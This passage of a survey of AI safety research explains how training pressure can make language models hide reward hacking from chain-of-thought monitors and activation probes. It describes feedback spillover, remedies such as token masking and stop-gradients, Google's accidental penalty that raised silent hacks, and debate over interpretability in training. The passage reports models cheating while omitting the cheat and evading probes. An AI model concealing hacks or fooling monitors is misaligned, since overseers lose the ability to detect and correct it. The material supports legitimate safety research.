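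The effect depends on which trait the adapter has learned. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. One trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the right adapter did. But the adapter's training data need not match the task. Adapters trained on a different body of text worked about as well as those trained on rewritten versions of the task data.

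Averaged over the nine tasks, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but retained less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues also tried adding gates, which learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. One gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. Another kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning but suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as preventative steering. These averages are uncertain enough that the size of any advantage is unclear.

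Adding gates also brought some of the triggers back. Riché and colleagues tested three tasks in which innocent prompts could still trigger the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting. They found no new triggers with the basic adapter, a few weak ones with the first gated version, and several obvious ones with the second, all weaker than those from inoculation prompting. On two of the tasks, they also had another AI model search for harmful behaviour in 20 conversations with each trained model, then tried the most effective prompts on all the trained models. These prompts did not make the models trained with the basic adapter or the first gated version significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much reduced.

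## Keeping training pressure off a model's reasoning and its detectors

Developers who try to keep a trait out of a model need a way to check whether they succeeded. They can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or build detectors that monitor the model's activations. Both methods become less informative if training rewards the model for looking good to them. Some researchers therefore try to keep certain training signals away from the reasoning and the detectors.

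### Why developers leave the reasoning unpenalized

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used one language model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, during programming tasks. This caught reward hacking far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. Heavier pressure led to the kind of concealment that Hochberg recounts, and in other experiments the concealment carried over to tasks outside training.

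Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule that developers should train on the final output and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. Following the rule does not guarantee honest reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. Leaving the reasoning unpenalized only avoids adding training pressure to omit more.

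### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* that showing the monitor only the final answer, seemingly the easiest way to follow the rule, is not enough to keep training pressure off the reasoning. When they penalized a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that they had tested a single task, and that the cheat was so easy that the model probably needed little or no reasoning to do it.

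The group, which included two developers of gradient routing, then extended the work to three environments. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) calls the effect "feedback spillover" and traces it to two causes.

One is the way policy gradients assign credit. Suppose a model writes reasoning c and then an answer y. It earns a task reward R and pays a penalty P that depends only on y. The ordinary update is

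(R − P)·∇log π(c) + (R − P)·∇log π(y | c)

The penalty appears in the first term even though the monitor never received c. Reasoning that mentions a cheat tends to lead to an answer that mentions it, so training makes that reasoning less likely.

The remedy is a simple mask that lets the penalty update only the answer's tokens. Drori and colleagues call it reward targeting. The update becomes

R·∇log π(c) + (R − P)·∇log π(y | c)

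In the constructed example below, a model answers the same question twice, using a forbidden hint both times. Both answers are correct, which earns each a reward of 1, but an answer that mentions the hint loses 1. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the two attempts.

| Attempt | Ordinary advantage, all tokens | Masked advantage, reasoning | Masked advantage, answer |
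|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint in reasoning and answer | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mentions the hint in neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the mask, neither piece of reasoning gains an advantage over the other. The mask removes only the penalty from the reasoning's update, whereas MONA would remove every later reward.

The other cause is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, while the mask only selects tokens. If a weight controls how readily the model writes "hint" anywhere, lowering it to make the word less likely in the answer will also make it less likely in the reasoning.

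Drori and colleagues therefore also tried using two models, which they call the "mind and face". The mind writes the reasoning, and the face reads it and writes the answer. What the face learns about presentation cannot change the mind's weights. But if the penalty still counts in the mind's reward, the mind can learn to write reasoning that leads the face to acceptable answers, so the mask is still needed.

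### What the remedies cost

Drori and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. They never trained against the monitor that read the reasoning. They used it only to measure whether the penalized content still appeared there.

| Task | Model | Penalized in the answer | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in a computer terminal | Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the script that checks the answer | No spillover, high training reward |
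| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen, 14 billion weights | Writing out the expanded derivative | Most of the expanded derivatives return to the reasoning, with no loss of reward |
| Questions with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Reasoning about as open as without a penalty, but training reward near zero |

In the terminal task, the researchers randomized the correct answer, so the only reliable way to find it was to read the checking script. The penalized model nearly always submitted the right answer, yet its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. This happened both when the word "verifier" triggered the penalty and when a language model judged the answer.

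In the hint task, which also had randomized answers, either remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but substantially lowered the training reward. That reward combines the task reward with the penalty, so a total near zero could reflect wrong answers, answers that still mentioned the hint, or both.

The polynomial task is weaker evidence of concealment. A reader pointed out that the unwanted behaviour there was writing the expanded derivative, so a model that left it out of its reasoning had stopped the behaviour rather than hiding it. The researchers agreed and now present the result as a large change in how the model reasons, caused by a penalty on its answers.

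Using three environments addresses Shah's objection about relying on one task, but his point about easy cheats still matters. Reading an answer from a hint takes almost no thought, so a model can do it without writing that step down. Drori and colleagues say their findings do not contradict earlier evidence that models keep their reasoning visible when they need it to complete the task. Their models left out steps they did not need to write, or described one method after clearly using another.

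### The accident in Google's training run

Training pressure can also reach a model's reasoning by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

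During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model was not cheating less. The share of cheating cases with no mention of the hack rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress by the 61% fall in hacking terms would have greatly overestimated the improvement, and a monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

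In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. It also suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader can sometimes be enough to protect it, which Drori and colleagues did not find in their environments. The results may differ because the penalties had different targets. Drori and colleagues penalized particular content in the answer that could equally appear in the reasoning, so the penalty was likely to affect the reasoning too. A penalty on a shortcut in a program puts less pressure on the model to change its vocabulary.

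The size of the effect may also depend on the model. Cheng notes that Gemini models tend to score better than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write there.

A token mask can protect only reasoning that a model writes down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. Developers would have to read the model's activations to monitor that thinking.

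### Two ways to train with a probe

A developer who has trained a probe to detect false statements from a model's activations could also use the probe in training to discourage the model from making such statements. What the model learns depends on whether the gradient passes through the probe.

Suppose a model makes a false statement when two activations, h1 and h2, add up to 2, and the probe reads only h1. Both start at 1. The existing loss, ½(h1 + h2 − 2)², is lowest when the model makes the statement, so the developer adds a penalty, ½h1², to discourage it. Backpropagating this penalty through the probe initially adds 1 to the gradient for h1 and nothing to the gradient for h2. Training ends with h1 at 0 and h2 at 2. The loss is zero and the probe detects nothing, but the model still makes the false statement.

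Freezing the probe's weights does not prevent this, because the gradient can still pass through the probe to the activations it reads. The developer has to block that path.

Reinforcement learning offers a way to do so. If the probe's score for a text is R, and R also depends on the model's weights through its activations, the gradient of the average reward is the average of two terms:

R·∇log π(text) + ∇R

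The second term describes how to change the score without changing the text. A stop-gradient on R removes this term, just as the stop-gradient on an event's probability removed a forecaster's incentive to influence the event. Alternatively, the developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model that reads the same text. The score then depends only on the text, so ∇R is zero.

Neither arrangement stops the model from exploiting errors in the probe. The remaining term still reinforces any text that scores well, including false statements that the probe classifies as true.

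### Rewarding fewer hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested the frozen-copy arrangement on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks.

The researchers began with Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 prompts asking for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims in the model's answers as supported or hallucinated. They used these labels to train one probe to find factual claims and another to predict whether they were hallucinated. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model could keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, run on a frozen copy of the original model, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was these scores multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

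After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that came from the system around the model:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

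The original model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one, so training does not account for the whole difference.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve simply by saying less. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than a point. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

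*Features as Rewards* also tested whether training had damaged the reward probes, by running them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's and using them to choose among 32 possible corrections. The system fixed or retracted essentially the same share of hallucinations. In its post on the paper, Goodfire takes this as evidence that it was much easier for training to change the model's behaviour than its representations.

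The result is encouraging but narrow. The check of the reward probes used a single random seed, and the frozen copy had removed any direct reward for changing the activations. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the grading would reveal answers that exploited flaws in the probes alone, but not false claims that Gemini also marks as true. The experiment did not compare this arrangement with backpropagating through the probes, so it does not measure how much blocking the gradient helped.

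### The dispute over interpretability in training

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, Goodfire proposed a broader plan to use interpretability tools, which reveal what a network represents internally, to choose what a model learns from each example. A model trained on mathematics solved in a pirate's voice, for instance, could learn the mathematics without the voice. Goodfire says that projecting the directions for the voice out of the gradient fails, because training still rewards the voice and the model finds another way to represent it. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", and it cites gradient routing, preventative steering and CAFT among its inspirations.

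Critics object that any detector used in training stops being an independent check. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect.

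The objection is especially strong for activations because there may be nothing left to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for hidden problems in the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still look at the activations. If training also uses the activations and the warning signs disappear, the developer may not be able to tell whether the problem is gone or only hidden. Some critics apply the same argument to Goodfire's proposal to choose which parts of the gradient to use. They argue that unless the tools identify every part correctly, the model can still learn the unwanted lesson through a part that nobody has labelled.

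One critic suggested that using only the score could be worse than backpropagation, because backpropagation might teach a model to fool one probe, while reinforcement learning might teach it to avoid thoughts that many probes could detect. The hallucination experiment did not test this, but testers could do so by training several kinds of new probes afterwards, as researchers did to find attributes that survived gradient reversal.

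Supporters answer that all training uses imperfect measures of what developers want, and that only experiments can show which ones fail under training pressure. Activations might reveal things that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. "Interpretability" also covers many methods, and damaging a simple probe need not damage the others. Supporters add that researchers have not yet shown current tools to be reliable enough for the final safety check that critics want to protect.

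One supporter said the pressure on a detector depends on whether the model has to defeat it to do well on the task. If so, the detector must withstand the full pressure of training. If an acceptable solution does equally well, the detector only has to make that solution slightly easier to learn than the bad one. This is often the case when the goal is to limit what fine-tuning generalizes to. Suppressing a hack that earns more reward than honest work is the harder case, and GRAFT avoids that pressure on the detector by routing updates instead of penalizing the hack.

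The same supporter was more worried about retraining a probe repeatedly during training. A fixed probe may stop detecting a concept that a newly trained one could still find. But if developers retrain the probe every hundred steps, training keeps pushing the model to represent the concept in ways that no such probe can detect. Retraining the probe would probably make the training method more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it.

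Some critics worry mainly about these incentives. They expect AI companies to adopt any technique that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and they think companies should instead wait until someone has shown that it doesn't.

Goodfire acknowledges the tension and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they must run at every step. A final test happens only once, so it can use slower tools, including AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's activations. The company describes this solution as hypothetical. It would fail if both sets of tools depended on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, because a model that learned to violate that assumption could avoid detection by both.
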